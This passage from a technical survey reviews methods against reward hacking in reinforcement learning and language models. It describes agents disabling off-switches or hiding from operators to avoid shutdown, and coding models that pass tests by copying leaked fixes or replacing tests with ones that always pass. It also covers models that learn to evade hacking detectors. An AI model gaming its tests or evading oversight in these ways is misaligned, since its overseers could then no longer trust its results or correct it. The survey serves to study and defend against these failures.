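Larger commands reveal more about the machine, but both the information and the heat grow as u². By the time a worn machine would have used up its allowance, the controller has at most 1 nat of evidence, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the right model. It needs about 13.8 nats to commit reliably on a healthy machine over 1,000 rounds while keeping the risk on a worn one at one in a million, and smaller commands or a longer wait don't help.

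A controller built for a machine known to be healthy would earn 1,000, while one that always stays within the worn machine's allowance can earn only about 45. Saligrama's theorem implies that any controller with that one-in-a-million safety guarantee loses at least about 860 of the 1,000 on a healthy machine. A better learning algorithm can't change this, because the evidence it would need doesn't exist.

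Changing the machine or its sensors can let the controller safely gather enough evidence to tell a healthy machine from a worn one. If the heat allowance recovers by 0.1 per round, the controller can keep testing safely and has enough evidence after about 256 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining allowance directly also works. A short test leaves a lasting difference between healthy and worn machines, which the controller can then measure repeatedly without adding heat.

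Partial knowledge can also be useful. In one of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components was faulty and the controller had 36 rounds to look for it. By ruling out some components, the controller earned an average of 0.39 per round, compared with 0.16 if it treated all eight as suspect and 1 if it knew which one was faulty.

Braking is an easier case because each safe stop also provides information. Suppose a car starts every trial 40 m from a wall and its brakes can slow it at a rate between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s². If it plans for the weakest brakes, it can start at 14.1 m/s. Each full stop gives a noisy measurement of the braking rate and uses up nothing. If the true rate is 5 m/s² and the car always plans with a lower confidence bound on it, its starting speed rises towards the ideal 20 m/s, and regret grows only as √(T ln T) over T trials.

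Planning with the average measurement would be dangerous because, after any number of trials, the average is too high half the time. The errors get smaller, but even a slight overestimate means the car can't stop in time. By the 11th trial, the chance of at least one crash is 82 percent.

### Penalising changes to other goals

The methods so far require someone to say what counts as unsafe. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tries to avoid this. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers see a mistake and correct the reward. A correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs, so the agent should stay able to pursue whatever reward the designers later choose.

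Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from that goal after taking action a in state s. The agent maximises its main reward minus

λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no trigger and no switch. The agent is cautious all the time, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

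Suppose a factory robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and could save time by knocking over a can of paint. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. The spill would change these values to 4, 7 and 10. The total change is 9 out of 30, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 9/30 ≈ 0.2, and the delivery is worth 0.8. A slightly slower route that leaves the paint alone is worth almost 1, so the robot takes it.

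The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve, mainly because of shutdown. If doing nothing would get the agent switched off, then hiding from its operators would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid: irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed, or stopping a pallet from reaching a person. The agent passed if it avoided the side effect and, where possible, still earned its reward.

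| Agent | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Full method, planning nine steps ahead | None |
| Same penalty, learned without planning | Off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Penalises losses only | Off-switch |

The version without planning failed because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, this comparison gives a difference of 1, while the real difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250.

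Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results, which suggests that many goals depend on the same few things. However, the environments were tiny, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. λ must also be chosen carefully. In the gridworlds, reaching the target ends the episode and removes every auxiliary goal, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task.

Like abstaining, the method depends on inaction being harmless. If a car is heading towards a crash, braking greatly changes what it can do afterwards, so the penalty would discourage braking.

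### When the safety signal is wrong too

These methods help with a bad reward only if the safety signal is correct in cases where the reward is wrong. This is somewhat plausible, since a collision is easier to define than good driving. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a yes-or-no signal partly because it is easier to provide than a detailed cost function.

The original SafeOpt fails this test because it uses the reward as its safety signal. With a threshold of 0.4, it would certify the exploit in the three-option bandit as safe and settle on it.

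A safety signal that is defined separately from the reward may still depend on the same sensor. Suppose the agent in Pan and colleagues' insulin simulation relied on a glucose monitor that reads 40 mg/dL too high. The reward would then favour too much insulin, and a backup controller set to act when the reading falls below 70 mg/dL would do nothing until the patient's true level fell below 30. A second monitor would help only if it failed for different reasons.

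A separate safety signal can also miss exploits that look harmless. A limit on collisions would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from ramming other boats, but not from circling the lagoon. Turner and colleagues point out that agents trained with safe exploration methods can still learn arbitrarily bad policies if the objective is wrong. Their penalty wouldn't stop the exploit in the three-option bandit either, because every option leaves the agent with the same choices in the next round.

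An agent that maximises reward also tends to find unsafe actions that the safety check misses, just as it finds responses that every reward model in an ensemble overrates. So it makes sense to test the safety signal most carefully on the actions with the highest observed rewards, using a measurement that is independent of both the reward and the safety check.

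## Comparing a learning policy with a trusted policy

Measuring the true reward throughout training is often impractical. The designer may already have a trusted policy, such as a small model that performs reasonably well and whose behaviour people have checked and accepted. If a learner starts to behave very differently from this policy, it may be exploiting an error in the reward. The designer can monitor this difference or limit it from the start.

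### Sudden falls in true reward

Pan and colleagues turned to trusted policies after studying how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and a diabetic patient, and for the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents of very different sizes and measured their true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

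In four of those cases the fall was abrupt, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. The car that never merges onto the highway is one example. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political harm from restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but might have caused unrest in a real city. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from smaller agents would not catch every such change. The correlation between proxy and true reward was also a poor warning sign, since it stayed positive in most cases even when agents were hacking.

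The fifth case was gradual, and whether it counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. Larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, so treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was cost and their proxy was health risk. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan reversed these roles, using a glucose simulation in which health was the true reward and the cost of insulin was the proxy.

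Training length can matter as well as agent size. In Riverraid, larger agents did no worse on true reward, but true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

### Scoring policies by their distance from a trusted one

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly from 74 traffic and COVID policies. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. A detector gets a trusted policy, usually a fairly small model, and must pick out the problematic policies without seeing the true reward.

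The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical distributions. A policy's score is either the mean difference over the run or the largest difference minus the smallest.

The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

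| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
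| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task. Both mean scores did about as well as guessing on the proxy that led cars to stop on the ramp, and the mean Jensen-Shannon score did worse than guessing on the COVID task. The range score did well on COVID, possibly because the policies differ mainly on the few days when one of them tightens restrictions early, and an average over 200 days hides those differences. On the ramp task, the trusted model had only four hidden units, so it may have differed from good larger policies about as much as from bad ones.

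Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which is higher when the detector catches more problematic policies and raises fewer false alarms. In five of the 15 results, including all three for merging traffic with wrong weights, that score equals what a detector would get by flagging every policy. In those cases, a designer who chose the threshold with the best F-1 score would reject every acceptable policy too.

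Distance from a trusted policy does not measure how much harm a policy does, though better distance measures might help. In the three-option bandit, the real improvement and the exploit are equally far from a policy that always plays the baseline.

### Stopping or reverting after a warning

After a warning, the designer can stop training, restore an earlier policy, or continue training with a limit on how far the learner may move from the trusted policy. Restoring an earlier policy makes sense for an agent like the one in Riverraid, whose true reward rose before it fell, if someone saved a copy from before the fall. If the problem starts at a certain model size, the fallback may have to be a smaller model.

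Pan and colleagues warn that adding the detector to the training objective, so that the learner avoids setting it off, would optimise the learner against the detector. The detector would then have to work on policies trained to evade it. Their benchmark tested detectors only on policies with no incentive to evade them.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for stopping training before true reward can fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches the boundary of the frequencies that policies can achieve, and then along that boundary. If the proxy's direction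 is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true reward rises at first, but it may fall once the boundary forces the policy to change direction.

Suppose the two directions differ by at most an angle θ, and training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could then be φ + θ away from the direction of movement, and true reward could fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. So training should stop when

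gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once proxy reward rises less than half as fast, for the same change in behaviour, as it did at the start.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many small gridworlds, trees and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even if most of the others would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

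The guarantee also depends on knowing θ. If the designer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. An expert who can evaluate the true reward in some cases could help estimate θ. In the three-option bandit, θ is about 131 degrees, so an agent that starts by choosing at random loses true reward from the first step, and there is no good time to stop.

### Choosing from a trusted policy's best actions

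The designer can also limit the learner from the beginning, for example with quantilisation. Everitt and colleagues' version chooses among high-reward states without a trusted policy. In Jessica Taylor's version, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, the agent ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by expected reward. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the trusted policy would take it.

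No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If every action has some hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × the trusted policy's expected cost

Suppose the trusted policy in the three-option bandit picks the baseline 98.9 percent of the time, the honest improvement 1 percent and the exploit 0.1 percent. The agent ranks the three options by observed reward:

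| q | Baseline | Honest improvement | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 0.011 | 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

A well-chosen q raises true reward considerably, but a slightly lower one ruins it. Observed reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't indicate where to stop lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects to quantilisation partly because lowering q seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

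The bound is useful only if the trusted policy rarely causes the harms that the reward misses. The post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that even if a teacher's reward misses some failures, it should still penalize the mistakes she often makes herself.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful ten-step sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the agent instead ranks whole sequences and picks once from the top tenth, the factor stays at 10, but the agent has to plan everything in advance. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

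Sources also disagree somewhat about whether a quantiliser would build a successor that simply maximises reward. MIRI suggests that it would avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the trusted policy, while *Embedded Agency* says there is no special reason for it to preserve its own design. Both can be right, because the 1/q limit applies to building a successor, as to any other action, but not to what the successor does afterwards.

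### KL penalties

Developers of language models usually limit training with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For each output the new model produces, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is than under the original, and the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe the ideal result of such training as

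new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × observed reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. An output that is impossible under the original model stays impossible. But *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the original model, only the proxy decides between them. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the penalty does nothing to correct it.

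As β rises, a rare exploit can become more likely than an improvement that was initially more common. With the trusted policy from the table, the honest improvement starts out ten times as likely as the exploit, but at β = 11.5 each has a probability of about 8 percent. True reward rises only from 0.5016 to 0.5024, at a β of 4 or 5, and then falls to 0.49 at β = 10 and 0.26 at β = 20. A quantiliser can do much better here because it multiplies the probability of every option wholly inside the top fraction by the same factor, however high the option's observed reward.

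### Limiting the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend two changes to the KL penalty. The first is to replace KL with the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio minus 1 instead of the ratio's logarithm. An output that the learning policy makes 100 times likelier adds about 4.6 to the KL average but 99 to the χ² average, each weighted by the output's probability under the learning policy. The second is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of comparing only their choices within each state.

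Their theorem assumes that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the trusted policy visits. It then gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Maximising that bound amounts to maximising

proxy reward − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. In the bandit, r is about 0.42, and the best policy by this formula plays the honest improvement 82 percent of the time and the exploit 18 percent. Its true reward is about 0.59. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 over the trusted policy, and the actual gain is about 0.09.

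Estimating r is the hard part. The trusted policy plays the exploit once in 1,000 rounds, so a sample of 500 rounds will probably not contain it. In such a sample, the two rewards would agree perfectly, r would seem to be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

Comparing states matters when small changes in behaviour add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step looked similar action by action, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues' detectors can also miss such differences because they compare only action probabilities.

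Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference in visits by training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher values are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato-watering gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
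| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who can't measure true reward couldn't have identified. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, though, so a bad choice is less likely. For chatbots that give a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits because there are no later states. In that setting, χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the original model. The KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs, so the gap between the two penalties is weak evidence that χ² is better.

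### When the trusted policy is an imitation

For language models, the trusted policy is often human behaviour, which the original model only imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent with the same action probabilities as the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

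The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every program that could be producing the human's actions. Each such program has a twin that behaves identically until some event E first happens, and then maximises reward. If E is simple to describe, the twin is only slightly longer, so it has almost as much weight. Both programs fit all data from before E equally well.

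The doom models in Golden Handcuffs use the same construction, but they make the agent cautious. Here, the agent is allowed to start maximising reward after a new event because a human might do the same.

If the twin is 30 bits longer, the agent can switch to its behaviour with a one-time increase in KL divergence of at most 30 bits (about 21 nats). It can then follow a nearly reward-maximising policy for the rest of its life without increasing the divergence further. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

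An experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was a separate model's score of how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, the original model was also likely to continue it.

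GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the agent with 20 nats of KL divergence 88.7 percent of the time, and to the agent with 10 nats 84.7 percent of the time. Ten nats corresponds roughly to a one-in-22,000 event, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had such a silent teacher. In longer conversations, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the per-token average.

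The experiment offers only modest support for the theory. The silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous, and its strategy wasn't simple for the reason given in the theorem, which is that the optimal strategy is simple. But the experiment does show that an agent can use up a small budget early and then settle into behaving in a way its demonstrators almost never would.

### An imitator that asks for help

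Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. Suppose three models put a driver's chance of braking at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and of swerving at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

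If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. If an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from the human is then within the same limit, so the agent never does anything the human would never do. The probability that the imitator asks for help goes to zero over time.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the group may lack the one model that would have ruled out an action. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to rely on this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also limits how far the agent can outperform people. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with Golden Handcuffs, which almost always leaves the agent free to maximise expected reward.

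### Recent tests on language models

Newer experiments also show weaknesses in KL penalties. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), a language model learned to exploit a reward model by producing unusual strings of tokens. Under a KL penalty, its training reward kept rising, while a separate reward used as a check rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the separate reward typically rose and then levelled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so this result is consistent with the argument for χ² penalties.

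*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularization worked better than a KL penalty across several tasks. This method steers training towards policies where the reward is less sensitive to small changes in the model, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. The paper also found that resetting the KL penalty's reference model during training led to more accurate rewards. But each reset lets the policy drift further from the model that people originally checked, so a designer should keep that original model as the fallback.

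Other methods change what the comparison measures. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for outlying responses in the reward model's internal representation and limits the policy in that representation instead of token by token. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts training updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts in maths tasks. Screening updates can also work without a trusted policy.

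Dandapanthula and colleagues first optimise the original model against a cheap automated judge, which draws out responses the judge may overrate. Experts label a sample of these, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and the developers then correct the judge and restart training from the original model. Labelling the original model's responses would seldom reveal the judge's errors. In their simplified theory, suppose the judge overrates 1,000 bad responses, and the original model produces one of them only once in every 1,000 responses. For 95 percent confidence, about 20,000 labels with this method are enough to find them all, while even 1.8 million labels on the original model's responses would leave some errors uncorrected, and strong optimisation could exploit them.

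Their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) gave results in the same direction. Corrections based on the original model's responses left the reward hacking in place, while those based on the new sample reduced it. The theory assumes the judge's scores are already fairly close to the experts', which Dandapanthula and colleagues say is usually impossible to verify.

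## Screening training updates for reward hacking

A limit based on a trusted policy restricts improvement as well as hacking, and a designer may not have a trusted policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead proposes screening the experiences an agent learns from. Before the agent learns from a suspicious experience, it predicts how the experience would change its behaviour, then judges that change by the rewards it has learned to expect so far. The method, called MCVL, implements an older theoretical idea that an agent should judge any change to itself by its current goals.

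### Testing an experience before learning from it

Many agents store their experience as transitions, each consisting of a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. The agent trains on random samples of these transitions, so a single transition with an inflated reward can affect many later updates.

An MCVL agent also trains a reward model, which predicts the observed reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. When it observes a new transition, it follows these steps:

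1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the transition without a check.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value function.
4. If the copy that used the transition scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the transition. If it scores lower, the agent discards the transition and restarts the episode.

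A copy's score is its average, over several runs of n steps, of

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, V̂ is the estimated value of everything after step n, and γ is the discount factor. The suspicious reward isn't part of this score. It affects only how one of the copies behaves.

In the Box Moving test task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom wrongly gives a reward of 5. To collect this reward repeatedly, the agent has to step on arrows that move the box down, and the copy that trains on the faulty reward learns to do this. The agent's reward model was trained on data without the faulty cell, so it predicts little reward for this behaviour, and the agent rejects the transition.

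The copies need a fairly long training period, which was 5,000 steps in the standard gridworld settings, because a single step hardly changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the value function already assigns the hack a high value and the check no longer detects it. An early version trained only one copy and compared it with the current policy, but the copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer.

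Restarting the episode also matters because an agent that carried on might encounter a second faulty reward further along the same path. Its store would then contain no transitions leading to that reward, so neither copy could learn to reach it and the check might miss the problem.

The check happens after the agent has acted. It can stop the agent from learning to repeat a hack, but it can't prevent the first instance or undo any harm from it.

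### What the 2ε guarantee covers

Suppose each score is within ε of the copy's true return, which is its expected discounted sum of true rewards. Then the agent rejects any transition that would lower true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and learning from a transition would lower true return from 1.0 to 0.75. The copy without the transition scores at least 0.9 and the copy with it scores at most 0.85, so the agent rejects the transition. If true return would fall only to 0.85, the copies could score 0.9 and 0.95, respectively, and the agent might accept the transition.

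When the agent scores its copies with an exact simulator and enough runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error on any action and ε_Q is the value function's. The standard gridworld settings were γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which make the two factors about 15.7 and 0.21. If the reward model is off by up to 0.05 and the value function by up to 1, ε is about 1. The guarantee then covers only changes in return of more than 2, when the highest possible return is 20 for rewards of at most 1 per step.

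Opryshko and colleagues argue that the method should do better than this in practice, because the same reward model and value function score both copies and many of the scoring errors cancel out. This seems plausible when the copies behave alike, but less so when one hacks the reward, because the copies then visit different states and their scoring errors may have little in common.

Both errors are measured against the true reward, but the reward model learns from the observed reward. The guarantee therefore assumes that the agent already estimates the true reward well, even where the observed reward is wrong. It also covers only one decision at a time, so it doesn't rule out a slow decline over thousands of accepted transitions.

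### Results with and without the check

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten random seeds per task. They compared it with an ordinary learner and with an "oracle" that trained on the true reward. To isolate the check's effect, they also tested an agent that accepted every transition and trained on the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training.

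| Task | Source of false reward | Fixed reward model, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that wrongly gives 5 | Matched the oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut with no penalty when the supervisor is away | Failed |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Failed |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to 10 | Matched the oracle |
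| Reacher | A hidden button that gives a robot arm 50 | Matched the oracle |
| Ant | A sensor fault at high speed and high contact force | Matched the oracle |
| HalfCheetah | A sensor fault when the front end is low at high speed | Matched the oracle |

The ordinary learner hacked its reward, while MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on all seven tasks. MCVL's average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower than the oracle's, but within the margin of error. An agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse in the three robot tasks, so MCVL didn't succeed just by keeping its initial policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty on distance from the initial policy, whatever its strength, would have ranked the oracle above both the initial policy and the hacking one.

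The last column of the table weakens the case for the check, because in five tasks, training a reward model on clean data and never updating it gave the same average result. The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten agents without it did worse than the worst oracle agent. The comparison in Tomato Watering is unfair because MCVL had information that the other agent lacked.

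The check also seems to make bad runs less likely. In one Ant run without it, the agent exploited errors in the fixed reward model, so its predicted return rose far beyond anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. In HalfCheetah, three agents without the check did worse than the worst oracle agent, compared with one MCVL agent. With only ten seeds, these counts are weak evidence.

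### What the agent needs to know in advance

MCVL needs an initial set of transitions that contains no hacking. In Box Moving, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner when it lacked this set. With 300 steps of initial training on such transitions, all ten agents avoided the hack.

For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in safe versions of the tasks, with the source of false reward removed. A designer can do that only for a hack they already know about, and could then probably fix the reward instead. The robot results are more encouraging because data from random behaviour was enough. Random movements almost never hold a button for 15 steps or reach high speed. Random data would not help with a hack that is easy to find by chance.

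In the three-option bandit, the result depends heavily on the initial data. Suppose the data covers the baseline and the honest improvement, and the agent then tries the exploit and receives 0.9. If its reward model had predicted 0.3 for the exploit, the copy that learns to play the exploit scores 0.3 and the other copy scores 0.7, so the agent rejects the transition. If the model had predicted 0.8, the agent accepts the transition, and its reward model then learns to predict 0.9 for the exploit.

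The agent can also reject a good discovery, for example if the data covers only the baseline and the reward model predicts 0.4 for the honest improvement. The check works when the model accurately predicts the reward for behaviour it hasn't seen, and a change in surroundings can make those predictions less accurate. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, the check became less reliable.

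The agent also needs a way to predict what its copies would do. In most of the tests, it ran them in the task's own simulator. A learned model of the environment worked as well in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one. In Tomato Watering, MCVL avoided hacking only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were actually wet. If the model had tracked only what the sensor showed, the copy that used the bucket would have seemed to water every tomato.

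Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that MCVL would not fix a case like CoastRunners. Hitting targets is a normal part of that game, so the reward model would learn from ordinary play that targets are valuable, and would give a high score to a boat that circles them. MCVL also requires significant but manageable extra computation, with training taking 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks.

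### Auditing language models during training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The training system or the developer, rather than the model, usually screens the updates for reward hacking.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such a system for two large models trained mainly on coding. A typical task asks the model to fix a bug in an old version of a program. Some early attempts passed the tests by downloading a newer version and copying the published fix. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the tasks, restricted network access, and ran a separate agent to look for other ways to cheat. Xiaomi fixed what the agent found and repeated the search until no exploit succeeded.

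During training, a grader compares the attempts at a coding task when some have passed and others have failed. If it confirms that an attempt relied on an outside or leaked answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group's average. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass and 2 of those cheated. Before the correction, the average reward is 0.5, and each passing attempt is 0.5 above it. After the correction, the average is 0.375. The six honest passes are now 0.625 above it and the two that cheated are 0.375 below it, so training discourages the cheating attempts.

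Xiaomi, which developed both models, reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout each model's training, or fewer than about 500 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step. This figure counts only the hacks that Xiaomi's system detected. If the system caught one hack in four, a logged rate of 2 percent would mean a real rate of 8 percent.

An outside test of the finished model provides a partly independent check. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a reward-hacking benchmark from the firm Gray Swan among the third-party evaluations run before release. This kind of test comes too late to protect the training run, which for Beam involved more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. It also covers only the kinds of hacking its tasks allow.

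### Confining flagged behaviour to removable parameters

Penalising flagged attempts can teach a model to hack in ways that the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, try to avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged. Their method, GRAFT, uses the detector to choose which parts of the model learn from each attempt.

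GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a trained model, one to retain and one to forget, and keeps the original parameters fixed. Training then works like this:

1. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on.
2. If the detector flags an attempt, only the forget set learns from it, with an update of double strength. Both sets learn from all other attempts.
3. The retain set also trains on its own with "anchor" tasks, usually similar tasks that offer no way to cheat.
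4. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

A flagged attempt earns the same reward as an unflagged one with the same result, so the model gains nothing by evading the detector. The fallback policy is the model without the forget set, and it is meant to keep the useful skills from training and lose the hacks.

Ward and colleagues' main test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The detector caught only the replaced tests.

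When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts. A developer relying on the detector would have thought this model was not cheating. With GRAFT, the full model replaced tests in up to 38 percent of attempts, but deleting the forget set reduced hacking of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than the original. When both sets learned from every attempt, deleting one still left a hacking rate of about 22 percent, so the larger reduction came from how GRAFT routed the updates.

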